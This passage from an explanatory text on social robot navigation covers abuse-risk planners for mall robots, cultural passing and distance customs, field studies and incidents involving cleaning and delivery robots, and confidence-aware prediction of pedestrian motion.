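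Adding the robot to the list of possible goals would solve part of the problem. A child heading for the exit and a child heading for the robot walk identically until the robot moves, and then only the second child changes course. The software can therefore use the robot's movement to tell the two goals apart, provided it treats the child's turn as a reaction to the robot.

Children are also hard to predict once they reach the robot. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) had a wheeled humanoid robot patrol a shopping mall in Osaka and ask people to let it through when they blocked its way. Some children kept blocking it, insulted it, or kicked and punched it. The researchers counted persistent offensive behaviour and physical violence as abuse, and judged 19 of 185 interactions (about 10%) to be abusive.

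They then fitted a formula for the probability of abuse, p:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −3.084 + 0.5935n + 0.003218t

Here n is the number of other children present and t is how long the interaction has lasted, in seconds. Each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by e^0.5935, or 1.8. Each additional minute multiplies them by 1.2, so one more child raises the odds about as much as three more minutes.

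For a child with three others after 30 seconds, the formula gives −3.084 + 1.781 + 0.097 = −1.207, a probability of 0.23. With one other child, it gives 0.084. The paper prints 0.048 for that case, which is the value for a child alone. The estimates come from only 19 cases of abuse by visitors to one mall, so another robot or building might produce quite different numbers.

Brščić and colleagues used this formula to help the robot escape. The planner simulated how the people nearby would move and searched for a path with low predicted risk. It classed anyone shorter than 1.4 m as a child, and the robot tended to move away from groups of short people and toward taller ones, who might be parents. In a test in the mall, the robot received less abuse with the planner than without it.

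The planner predicted successfully in an unusual way, using the size of the group and the time elapsed instead of any particular child's intentions. A car can similarly use the time of day outside a school.

### What the children said

In *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues let visitors interact freely with a robot in a mall and asked children who had seriously mistreated it about their motives. They obtained usable interviews with 23 children, aged five to nine. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed mistreating it, and the children tended to see it as more like a person than a machine. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing to it.

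The young children gave these explanations to an unfamiliar adult who had just caught them misbehaving, so some may have chosen the answer that sounded least bad. Still, curiosity about reactions fits the behaviour well. Such curiosity also makes a child's goal hard to infer from movement, because a child who steps in front of the robot to see what happens may look exactly like one who hasn't noticed it.

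A robot that flees whenever children gather round it could easily start a game of chase, because fleeing gives a reaction to any child who wants one. The mall test suggests that this didn't cancel out the benefit of fleeing during the trial, but children who meet the same robot every week would have more time to discover the game.

### Running away from short people

Most of the children's interactions with the robot in the mall, 166 of 185, involved no abuse. Even in the riskiest example above, a group of four children, the formula gives a 77% chance of no abuse. A robot that left 100 such groups would avoid about 23 cases of abuse, but it would also leave about 77 groups that would not have abused it.

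The cost also falls unevenly. Suppose the robot leaves as soon as the predicted risk reaches 20%:

| Other children present | Risk after 30 seconds | Time until the robot leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.8% | 8 min 48 s |
| 1 | 8.4% | 5 min 43 s |
| 2 | 14% | 2 min 39 s |
| 3 | 23% | At once |

A child on her own would have nearly nine minutes with the robot, but if she came with three friends, it would drive off as they arrived. The formula doesn't account for her behavior, so the robot would leave even if she were politely asking for directions to the toilets. If its job is to guide visitors, it would leave some of them without help because they are children in a group.

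Height is a crude way to identify children, too. Many wheelchair users and some short adults are below 1.4 m, and many 12-year-olds are taller. Estimating age from faces may not work better. The system in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) had an average error of 4.64 years for children on one set of photographs, enough to confuse an 8-year-old with a 12-year-old.

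A fairer planner would start with the formula's estimate and update it from what the children do. Answering the robot's greeting would lower the risk, and blocking its path a second time would raise it. The robot would sometimes leave too late and take a kick, which seems to me an acceptable price for not avoiding everyone else, as long as the robot is sturdy and can't fall on anybody. (Adults obstruct robots as well, so judging by conduct would also cover people whom a height limit misses.)

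To learn such a rule, the robot must stay in some encounters it would normally leave. If it always drives away from four children within seconds, nobody can tell whether they would have kicked it or said hello. An operator could have it stay with randomly chosen groups while an attendant watches, and count how many it had no reason to avoid.

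## How much do distance and passing customs differ between cultures?

Distance and passing customs differ between countries, and a robot that ignores them may come too close or dodge to the wrong side. But it will also misjudge many people if it judges them by their country. The differences look larger or smaller depending on whether researchers ask people about distance, watch them walk, or put them next to a robot.

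### Distances marked on a drawing

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2013 survey of 8,943 people in 42 countries on how close another person could comfortably come. Participants saw a drawing of two human figures with a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being one figure and marked where the other should stop for a comfortable conversation. They answered separately for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

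National average distances from strangers ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to 140 cm in Romania, according to The Psychologist. The Romanian sample was only 56 people, 48 of them women. Romania also had some of the shortest distances for people the participants knew well, as reported in MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). A single "closeness" setting for Romania would therefore not match even the distances participants gave on paper.

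Age and sex mattered much less. On average, women wanted 3.7 cm more distance than men did from strangers and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances. An age difference of 40 years added about 3 cm to the distance people wanted from acquaintances and those close to them, but had no clear effect for strangers. Climate had a larger effect. People let strangers come 0.8 cm closer for each degree of higher average temperature, which partly fits Hall's idea that southern Europeans, Latin Americans and Arabs stand closer together.

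These answers are weak evidence of how much distance people want when walking past someone. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not actual choices, and their question, like most of Hall's examples, was about conversation. If a person walking at 1.2 m/s passes an oncoming robot moving at 0.33 m/s, with 0.8 m between their centres at the closest point, they are within 1.4 m of each other for only 1.5 seconds. Someone who wants 1.4 m for a conversation may not mind being closer for that long, or may mind it more because the robot is moving.

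### Walking in single file

Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, measured how people actually walk. Groups of up to 34 people in India and Germany went round a 17.3 m loop that was too narrow for overtaking. People walking alone went at almost the same speed in both countries, 1.27 m/s in India and 1.24 m/s in Germany. In a line, the Indian walkers kept closer together. The researchers described this with a straight line:

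h = a + bv

Here h is the length of corridor per person, v is the walking speed, a is the space each person needs when standing still, and b is the extra space each person needs for each additional metre per second of speed. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds results from France.

| Country | a | b | Space per person at 0.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 0.22 m | 0.89 s | 0.67 m |
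| Germany | 0.36 m | 1.04 s | 0.88 m |
| France | 0.45 m | 0.75 s | 0.83 m |

A 20 cm difference in spacing is enough to make a robot's forecast wrong. Suppose a robot using the German values detects a line of Indian walkers 0.67 m apart. It predicts that they will walk at 0.29 m/s, but they are walking at 0.5 m/s, so after three seconds they are 0.6 m ahead of their predicted position.

Nationality may not explain the whole gap. The Indian group was all male and walked outdoors, while the German group included women. Spacing at a standstill also differed by 9 cm between the French and German walkers, compared with 14 cm between the Germans and the Indians. But at 0.5 m/s the French-German difference was only about 5 cm, and *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* suggests "a kind of universality" in how people walk.

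### Standing next to a robot

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, tested 12 Arab and 12 German participants with two Nao robots, each 56 cm tall. Participants arranged the robots and themselves as if all three were having a conversation. On average, the Arab participants stood 66 cm from the robots and the Germans 86 cm.

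The researchers then had the robots walk up to mostly the same people and stop at either 65 or 85 cm. Each group split evenly, six to six, although most Arabs should have preferred 65 cm and most Germans 85 cm if each group wanted its own distance. In both groups, people who chose the closer setting had reported less anxiety about robots beforehand.

In the second test, half of the participants didn't notice that the distance had changed. The robots also spoke gibberish, which unsettled some participants, including two Germans who thought the robots were planning to attack. Among those who did notice the change, five of six Arabs and four of seven Germans preferred the setting based on their own group. The sample was too small to determine whether culture or anxiety matters more, but the study shows that a preference measured while a robot stands still may not hold once it approaches.

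*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* addresses how a robot should approach several people at once.

### Recordings from five countries

Most pedestrian datasets come from a single country, so researchers can't use them to compare customs. In *ACME* (July 2026), Marpally, Wang and colleagues presented recordings from eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Germany and Spain. Operators drove or walked robots through busy places towards a chosen goal, recording 29.35 hours of data from the robots' sensors. Overhead cameras recorded another 43.5 hours, with about 72,000 pedestrian tracks. Software did the tracking, and people checked and corrected the results.

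The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the pedestrian comparisons cover seven sites in four countries. Singapore and Japan supplied 81% of the tracks.

The robots differed too. In Singapore, the robot was a four-legged machine about 40 cm tall. In Japan and at one American site, it was a suitcase with a person holding the handle. Marpally and colleagues say pedestrians at the Japanese sites reacted mainly to the person. The data therefore can't show whether people in Singapore and Japan treat the same robot differently.

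### Which side people pass on

To compare passing customs, Marpally and colleagues found every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 m of each other. At the closest point, they recorded where one person was relative to the direction the other was walking. If two people walking toward each other both keep to the right, each has the other on the left.

People tended to pass on the side their country drives on. In the United States and Germany, they clearly passed on the right. In Singapore and at the Japanese science museum, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less so in narrow ones. At the crowded Asian sites, more of the closest encounters were directly ahead or behind, because people followed each other in lanes.

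This is the strongest evidence in ACME for a difference in custom. Crowding can weaken a side preference, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse one. A badly placed door could send people to the left in one building, but it is unlikely to explain why the American and German sites agree and differ from Singapore and the museum.

*A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density* also reports that Japanese pedestrians keep left in corridors, and adds that they generally overtake on the right. Its more successful model produces both habits from the single assumption that everyone else will drift to their own left. An oncoming person would drift to the walker's right, so the walker moves left. Someone ahead going the same way would drift to the walker's left, so the walker overtakes on the right. A robot needs both habits, because if it always kept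 left, it would overtake on the wrong side.

Driving on one side of the road doesn't seem to make people drift to that side whenever they walk. *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking* (Thomas, Churches and colleagues, 2017) tested Swiss and Australian students as they carried trays of water through a doorway. On average, the Swiss, who drive on the right, passed 6.4 mm to the right of centre, and the Australians, who drive on the left, passed 1.3 mm to the right. The overall difference between the countries was not significant, and a few millimetres would not help anyone avoid a collision. The custom probably matters mainly when two people have to agree on a side.

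People may not expect a robot to follow the custom either. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* (Ohnishi, Beraldo and Takahashi, 2026) cites an earlier study in which driving side did not significantly affect how people rated a robot that followed a wall. In the paper's own experiment, 35 Japanese students mostly preferred a robotic wheelchair that drove straight along the left-hand wall. The researchers did not repeat the test in a mirrored corridor, so the students may have liked the straight path, the left side or both.

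### How close people came

Marpally and colleagues also averaged the distance at the closest point for each direction. In open areas, the distance in front was similar across the sites, though slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. In corridors, the distance in front was closer to 2.5 m in the United States and Singapore. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas, but corridor widths varied, so the researchers advise against attributing differences in side distance to culture.

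The similar distances in front do not contradict the answers on paper. When two people pass head-on, they are side by side at the closest point, so the frontal figure comes mostly from people who were following someone or crossing their path. The 4 m limit also excludes anyone who kept further away, which makes the sites look more alike. To compare how much room people leave when they approach each other, a study would have to measure the distance at which they start to turn.

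### Forecasts in unfamiliar places

Marpally and colleagues then tested whether predictors trained on ETH/UCY, the small standard dataset, still worked on ACME. They measured average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between predicted and actual positions, on the best of 20 forecasts, so a robot acting on one forecast would do worse.

| Predictor | ETH/UCY | All of ACME | ACME, moving people only |
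| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social GAN | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 0.75 m |
| SGNet | 0.22 m | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 0.54 m |
| TUTR | 0.22 m | 0.31 m | 0.56 m |
| MoFlow | 0.21 m | 0.31 m | 0.54 m |

MoFlow's error rose from 0.21 m on ETH/UCY to 0.31 m on ACME, and to 0.54 m for people in ACME who averaged more than 0.5 m/s. The 0.54 m figure is the fairer comparison because most people in ETH/UCY are walking, and people standing still are easier to predict. If the error for people standing still was close to zero, they made up roughly 45% of the ACME test.

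SGNet performed almost the same as MoFlow on ETH/UCY, the standard test, but clearly worse on ACME, so ETH/UCY results were a poor guide to which predictor would perform best elsewhere.

These results don't isolate the effect of culture. The test combined all the sites, with no separate errors for each country. The Asian sites were also more crowded than the American and German ones. Museum visitors slow down to look at exhibits, and people walk faster outdoors, which increases errors in metres even if the forecasts are just as accurate relative to the distance walked. Some of the error may come from converting camera images into positions on the floor. Apart from the museum, every site was a university campus, so the dataset provides little evidence about markets, hospitals or railway stations.

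A better test would be to train a predictor at one American site, then try it at another American site and a Japanese site with similar crowding and layouts. If the error rose equally at both, the cause would be the new location rather than the new country. To test the passing side alone, researchers could mirror the recordings, which would swap left and right but keep speeds, distances and crowding the same.

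### One distance, national settings or adaptation

A designer could give every robot one cautious distance, choose settings by country, or have the robot adapt to the people around it.

**One cautious distance** is easy to check and avoids guessing anyone's background. But a distance large enough for the most reserved people doesn't fit in many buildings. Even 1.2 m was too much for the 2 m corridor described earlier, and in a crowd the robot would freeze. More distance isn't always more comfortable either. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study with ten people in which a robot moved to the side of a corridor as it approached. Participants found it uncomfortably close when it moved aside at 6 m, but some were confused when it did so at 10 m. This design also doesn't settle which side to pass on, since neither side is more cautious.

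Setting a robot's behavior by country works better for choosing which side to pass on than for choosing how much distance to keep. ACME suggests that the country gives a useful first guess at which side people will take. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) measures how often a planner passes, overtakes and crosses on each side, so a designer can check whether a robot follows the local custom.

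A national average for distance describes too few people. In the Nao experiment, the standard deviation was 20 cm among the Arab participants and 26 cm among the Germans, at least as large as the 20 cm gap between the two averages. If both groups followed a normal distribution, about 31% of the Arabs and 35% of the Germans would be closer to the other group's average than to their own. So a robot that used the average for each person's background would still choose the worse of the two distances for about a third of them.

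A robot wouldn't know everyone's background, and if it guessed nationality from faces or clothes, it would treat some people who grew up locally as foreigners. The passing side should therefore be set for each building and apply to everyone in it.

A robot that follows the local passing custom can still block visitors. Suppose 80% of people in a Japanese station pass on the left, so the robot always moves to its left. If a German tourist walking toward it starts to move to her right, they end up on the same side of the corridor, and the robot blocks her.

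A robot could adapt to different passing customs if it treated the local custom as a starting probability and updated it as a person moved. If a step to the right is four times as likely from someone who means to pass on the right as from someone who means to pass on the left, then seeing that step should multiply the robot's odds of a right-hand pass by four.

| Steps to the right seen | Probability of passing on the left, starting from the custom | Starting from 50% |
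| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% |

Relying on the custom delays the robot's correct guess about the tourist by one step, or about 0.6 seconds, but it lets the robot signal the usual side to everyone else before they show a preference. The robot can also learn the habits of the building. If its starting guess counts as ten passes, eight of them on the left, and it then sees 18 of 40 people pass on the left, its new estimate of the share who pass on the left is 26 ÷ 50, or 52%. Because that is close to even, the robot should wait for each person in that building to show a side.

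Distance is harder to learn, because people who are close together may lack room, like the hotel guests squeezing past each other at checkout time. A robot that copied their gaps would come too close to people elsewhere. A robot can treat someone stepping away as a sign that it is too close, but someone who stays put may be comfortable, trapped against a wall or unaware of the robot.

It seems most sensible for a robot to start with the local passing side and a generous distance where there is room, then adjust both as people react. It should increase the distance quickly when someone seems to want more room, and reduce it slowly when they seem willing to accept less. The robot will sometimes take a longer route than necessary, and it may still have to wait in a narrow corridor. Ohnishi and colleagues found that robotic wheelchair users varied in their preferences about wall distance and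 turning, and suggest settings for individual users. A regular passenger can enter her preferences, but the wheelchair will usually have only a few seconds to infer those of the people it passes.

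## What has happened where robots share space with the public?

Cleaning and delivery robots now work among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Most encounters end without contact, often because the person moves out of the way.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. They chose 40 noteworthy moments to analyse closely, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

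In one clip, a robot met a couple and a mother with her child crossing a hall. It had time to drive clear of them, but it stopped in their path. They stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether it was giving way or stuck. After a few seconds they walked round it, and it set off again into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. The robot would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only collisions.

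In another clip, a robot headed for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, and one of them made more room. The robot then turned and drove round the queue, so the third person had to move as well. This differs from the freezing robot problem because the robot stopped after people had already made room.

The robot needed to recognise that people were queuing and that the gap led only to the counter. A better trajectory forecast would hardly have helped, since people in a queue mostly stand still. In a similar case outside a toilet, a robot drove between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its way, and then stopped in front of the door.

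Timing mattered too. One robot cleaned around a closed gate without trouble until passengers came off a plane and the robot got stuck among them. A supervisor had to drive it away. The robot could have used the arrivals schedule to anticipate the crowd, much as a car outside a school can use the time of day. Staff preferred to run the robots at night. They considered the robots a success, although supervising them had become an extra part of the job.

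### How many people change course

In August 2023, researchers filmed people passing two autonomous cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, and coded the behaviour of 498 of them. People changed their path more often around the larger robot, a sweeper 1.5 m tall (64%), than around the smaller one (48%). The sweeper also had visible brushes and took up more of the passage, so its height may not explain the difference. People also changed their path more often when a robot drove in an offset rectangular pattern, with more and tighter turns (61%), than when it drove in circles (48%).

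Only 38 people looked at a phone. Half of them changed their path, compared with 55% of the others, which is not a significant difference. But with so few phone users, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction. Two coders also agreed on who was distracted only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025) reports 25 observed encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five stopped or slowed, and nine did not react. Because the sample is so small, the true share of people who veer could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%. The paper gives both 36% and 64% as the share of people who made no significant change, but only 36% matches its counts.

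The largest of these studies of yielding took place in Amsterdam in 2022. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) describes more than 30 hours spent observing a robot that an operator drove at 1 m/s. The operator ignored people unless someone was within 50 cm of the robot's front. Observers recorded 427 conflicts, meaning encounters that would end in a collision if neither party changed speed or direction. In 13 of them, the person didn't yield and the operator had to make an emergency stop.

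| Place | Who counted | Share who changed path or speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ulm | Everyone who walked through the robot's area | 55% (path only) |
| West Hollywood | People who met a delivery robot | 64% |
| Amsterdam | People on a collision course with the robot | About 97% |

These percentages depend mostly on which people each study counted. Someone walking 5 m to the side of a cleaning robot has no reason to react, but someone in front of the Amsterdam robot had to move or make it stop.

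People walking alone also yielded earlier than pairs, and pairs earlier than larger groups. Older pedestrians yielded later than younger ones on pavements about 1.5 m wide, but earlier on wide pavements. People standing still accounted for only 14 of the conflicts but 5 of the 13 emergency stops. Zhou found these patterns after collecting the data and did not test them statistically. The observers judged age by appearance.

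### Coming close as a complaint

Some of the Amsterdam pedestrians also gave interviews just after meeting the robot. Those who felt strongly that it should change its behaviour often passed very close to it and watched it for most of their approach. People with pushchairs also kept less distance from it and looked at it longer. The observers took this to mean that they expected the robot to yield.

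This evidence is limited, with only 32 interviews and seven conflicts with pushchairs. If it holds up, a robot that learns acceptable distances from how close people come would mistake the people who objected to it most for the ones most comfortable around it.

### Testing, blocking and helping

In about 9% of the Amsterdam conflicts, people reacted to the robot in ways that had little to do with getting past it. Thirteen stopped or slowed to look, nine deliberately blocked its path, four filmed it, three touched it and two jumped over it. Others made kicking motions, gestured or shouted. The robot's novelty probably raised these numbers.

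Some people want to find out whether a robot will stop, and a list of possible goals made up of exits and shops leaves that out. Of the nine people who blocked the Amsterdam robot, five moved at a late stage and three forced an emergency stop. The observers suspected that people gave up because the robot didn't react. If they were right, this would be useful to designers, since the children in the Osaka mall often wanted a reaction. But a robot can't safely discourage people by driving at them, and the Amsterdam robot had an operator ready to stop it.

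People also help robots. Brown and colleagues cite observations from Tallinn, Estonia, where passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow. Software that tracks only positions can hardly distinguish someone bending down to push the robot from someone blocking it, so it might stop the wheels just as the person pushes.

### Wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and slow walkers

Zhou suggests that a robot should consider whether a person is aware of it and how much effort it would take her to yield. The operator seems to have done this without thinking. Despite instructions to ignore everyone, the operator gave way to all three people carrying large boxes and noticed having done so only afterwards.

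Awareness and effort matter especially for disabled pedestrians, but none of these field studies reports separate results for wheelchair users or blind people. Zhou mentions a case of delivery robots blocking a wheelchair user. Beyond that case, we can calculate where the methods in earlier sections would go wrong.

**Wheelchair users.** The cooperative planners predict that people will step aside, but most wheelchairs can't move sideways. A wheelchair that turns 20° must roll 0.9 m forward to shift 0.3 m to the side. A kerb may prevent a larger sideways shift. Marohn reports that people in crowded parts of West Hollywood often veered into the street to get round robots and other pedestrians, which a wheelchair user may be unable to do.

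A blind pedestrian can't see a robot's legible motion, so the robot has to use sound to show which side it will pass on. A long cane finds obstacles only about a step ahead. If the robot and the person approach each other at 1 m/s each and the cane touches the robot from 1 m away, they meet half a second later. Head direction is also a poor clue to where a blind person is going.

Software that uses the social force model with its average preferred speed of 1.34 m/s can misjudge slow walkers. If a man walks at a steady 0.6 m/s, the software predicts that he will speed up, and after three seconds it places him almost 1.9 m ahead of his actual position. A robot planning to pass behind him could drive into him. The constant-velocity forecast would get his speed right.

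Forecasts that assume constant velocity can be inaccurate for people with an uneven gait. If a woman on crutches sways 10 cm to the side between two positions recorded 0.4 seconds apart, a forecast based on only those positions puts her 1.2 m off course after 4.8 seconds. Averaging her movement over a few strides would remove most of this error, but the forecast would respond more slowly when she really turns.

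### The Tallinn bus accident

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and the bus and the robot collided. The sudden braking made standing passengers fall, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A count of people struck by robots would not include these injuries.

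The robot seems to have made an error in perception, not in inferring anyone's intentions. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that, according to Starship, the robot misread the signal. The company blamed the evening light, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) reports that the company also said a light sensor had not worked properly.

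If Starship's published explanation is right, street design contributed too, because there was a bright advertisement behind a traffic light. But a robot that misreads a signal can still detect an approaching bus and calculate its time to collision. The explanation doesn't cover whether the robot made this check or, if it did, why the check failed.

Tallinn's transport company also said the robot left the scene, which may be an offence, but Starship said the robot's data show that it waited at the roadside for several minutes, out of the way of traffic. Daily Baltic reported that police would investigate. Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction.

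### Other incidents, sorted by cause

Two people say that robots hit them, but the cause has not been established in either case. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a parking attendant alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in a university parking garage in autumn 2023. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she is 73 and alleges that the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist also plans to sue after a robot allegedly struck him.

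KIRO 7's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes less serious problems, including two delivery robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out.

| Incident | Most likely cause | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bus accident, Tallinn | Perception, with street design contributing | The company's account |
| Robots smashing into glass bus shelters | Perception | A guess, since sensors often see through glass |
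| Robot caught among passengers at an airport gate | Prediction | Video |
| Two robots in a standoff, Miami | Planning | An eyewitness |
| Robots stuck in snow | Street conditions | News reports |
| Parking attendant knocked down, Arizona | Unknown | A lawsuit |
| Cyclist struck, New Jersey | Unknown | His allegation |

None of these reports attributes an incident to a remote operator, and no delivery robot incident in the table can be traced to a wrong prediction of a pedestrian's movement. But the only two incidents with no known cause are those in which a robot allegedly hit someone. To find out whether prediction failed, investigators would need the robot's logs, including the software's predictions of where the person would go.

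### Yielding and passage width in the rules

Some places legally require robots to yield to pedestrians. Florida's statute gives "personal delivery devices" the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but they must yield to pedestrians, obey signals and not interfere unreasonably with anyone. Other places restrict where robots can go. Zhou mentions a partial ban in San Francisco.

A robot can arguably meet a duty to yield and still block someone's way, as the airport robot did when it stopped in front of the mother and child. In later research on narrow spaces, Zhou found that when a robot had behaved inappropriately, people strongly preferred that it move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. A rule could require this, but moving aside works only where there is room.

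Accessibility standards give a figure for room, but for the pavement and not for robots. The US Access Board's 2023 guidelines for public rights-of-way call for a clear width of at least 48 inches (1.22 m) and allow 30 inches (0.76 m) for a wheelchair. The Amsterdam robot was 0.67 m wide:

| Clear width of pavement | Left beside the robot | Room for a 0.76 m wheelchair? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.22 m | 0.55 m | No |
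| 1.5 m | 0.83 m | Yes, with 7 cm to spare |
| 2 m | 1.33 m | Yes |

So on a pavement that just meets the guidelines, a robot of this size can't make room for a wheelchair user by stopping, even at the very edge. It has to back out, or wait somewhere wider before it enters. A more useful rule would set the width a robot must leave free when it stops, including on kerb ramps.

### Distances and near misses

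Neither Estonia nor the United States seems to have an official national count of injuries or complaints involving delivery robots. Calculating a rate would also require the distance the robots travelled. 凤凰网 reports that Starship's website claims more than ten million deliveries and 99% autonomous movement. Neither figure shows how far the robots drove among pedestrians, how often they braked for someone, or how often a stranger pushed a stuck robot free.

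Operators probably have much of this information. The Amsterdam robot made an emergency stop about once every 2.3 hours. If delivery robots did so only a tenth as often, and each delivery took half an hour, ten million deliveries would include more than 200,000 emergency stops. The real number could be far higher or lower, but even a small sample of stops with sensor data would show whether the robots had failed to detect people or had mispredicted what they would do.

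KIRO 7 reports that cities are exploring data-sharing arrangements with operators. To make the data useful for safety, a city could ask for the distance robots travel on pavements of each width, emergency stops, remote takeovers, and every time a robot blocked someone for more than a few seconds. It would also need a way for pedestrians to report problems, because a robot that fails to detect a person won't record a near miss with them.

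## Can a robot tell when its model of a person is wrong?

A robot's forecast of a person's path can be wrong because she is avoiding something the robot hasn't detected, or because her destination isn't among those it considers. Designers can't list everything the software leaves out, but the software can compare its recent forecasts with what she did and rely less on the next one if they were poor.

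### Inferring beta as well as the goal

Designers usually fix the noisy-rational model's rationality parameter, β, in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead estimate it during the encounter. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains a person, not of how rational she is. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but her path will be a poor fit for a model that doesn't include the spill.

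The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every movement. If no listed goal explains the movement, the low values gain probability. The forecast averages over all the values, so it spreads out as this happens. The planner rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision at some moment, so a wider forecast usually makes it leave the person more room.

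Suppose the person in the lobby with two exits alternates between straight and left steps. The software compares the possibility that β is 2 and she is going to one of the exits with the possibility that the model has failed and she steps at random. For either exit, four alternating steps have a probability of 0.73² × 0.27² = 0.039. With random steps it is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that the model has failed is 0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 0.039) = 62%.

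| Steps seen | Probability of failure if she alternates | Probability of failure if she walks straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 30% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% |
| 16 | 87% | 0.5% |

At half a second per step, the first four steps take 2 seconds and the first eight take 4. A child running at 3 m/s covers 6 m in 2 seconds and 12 m in 4. A running child takes quicker steps, but even at three steps a second, she covers 4 m before the software has recorded four steps.

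Failures are easier to detect in a stricter model. With β = 4, four alternating steps would raise the probability of failure to 85%, but an ordinary sidestep would also count more heavily against the model.

The last column of the table also describes someone walking steadily to the unlisted noticeboard in front of exit A. Her steps match those of someone heading for exit A, so β stays high until she stops.

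A run of accurate predictions also delays detection. If she takes eight straight steps and then starts to alternate, the software needs 20 more steps before it rates model failure as more likely than not. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities for β move back towards equal between observations, so older steps count for less.

### The coffee spill test

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared a version of the drone that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 (very low confidence) and the other at 10 (very high confidence).

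All three versions did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the walker and took longer to reach the robot's goal.

Surprisingly, the low-confidence version came closer even though its forecast was the widest. The 1% limit may be part of the reason. The quadcopter had to stay out of a 0.3 m square around the person, in a room 3.66 m on a side. A forecast spread evenly over that room puts only 0.7% of the probability in any such square, which is under the limit (before adding a margin for the quadcopter's own flying errors). A very uncertain forecast can therefore lead a planner to leave less room around a person.

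In a third test, people walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which wasn't a known goal. All three versions kept similar distances from people, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds sooner. The mismatch was fairly easy to detect because people on the last leg were heading for neither known goal. An unknown goal just in front of a known one would have been a harder test.

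The walkers were replayed recordings, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter, although the method doesn't rely on people reacting. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the method at greater length and demonstrates it with a real quadcopter and one pedestrian.

### From one pedestrian to five

Forecasting several people together takes much more computation than forecasting each one alone. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the ways people affect each other and relies on β, the robot's confidence in its model of a person, to compensate. If one person swerves around another, the simple model predicts her movement poorly, so β falls and the forecast widens. The paper demonstrates the method with two quadcopters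 and two people but presents the widening as a hypothesis.

The wide forecasts become a problem with more people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimated β and the goal together for up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. A graphics processor updated one person's forecast about 125 times a second, but the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious.

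They solved this by assigning almost no probability to fast movements by anyone standing still. This freed up floor space for the robot, but it also left the robot without warning if a child standing by her father suddenly runs. The researchers saw some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed. They don't say whether this change contributed.

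### Regions drawn from past errors

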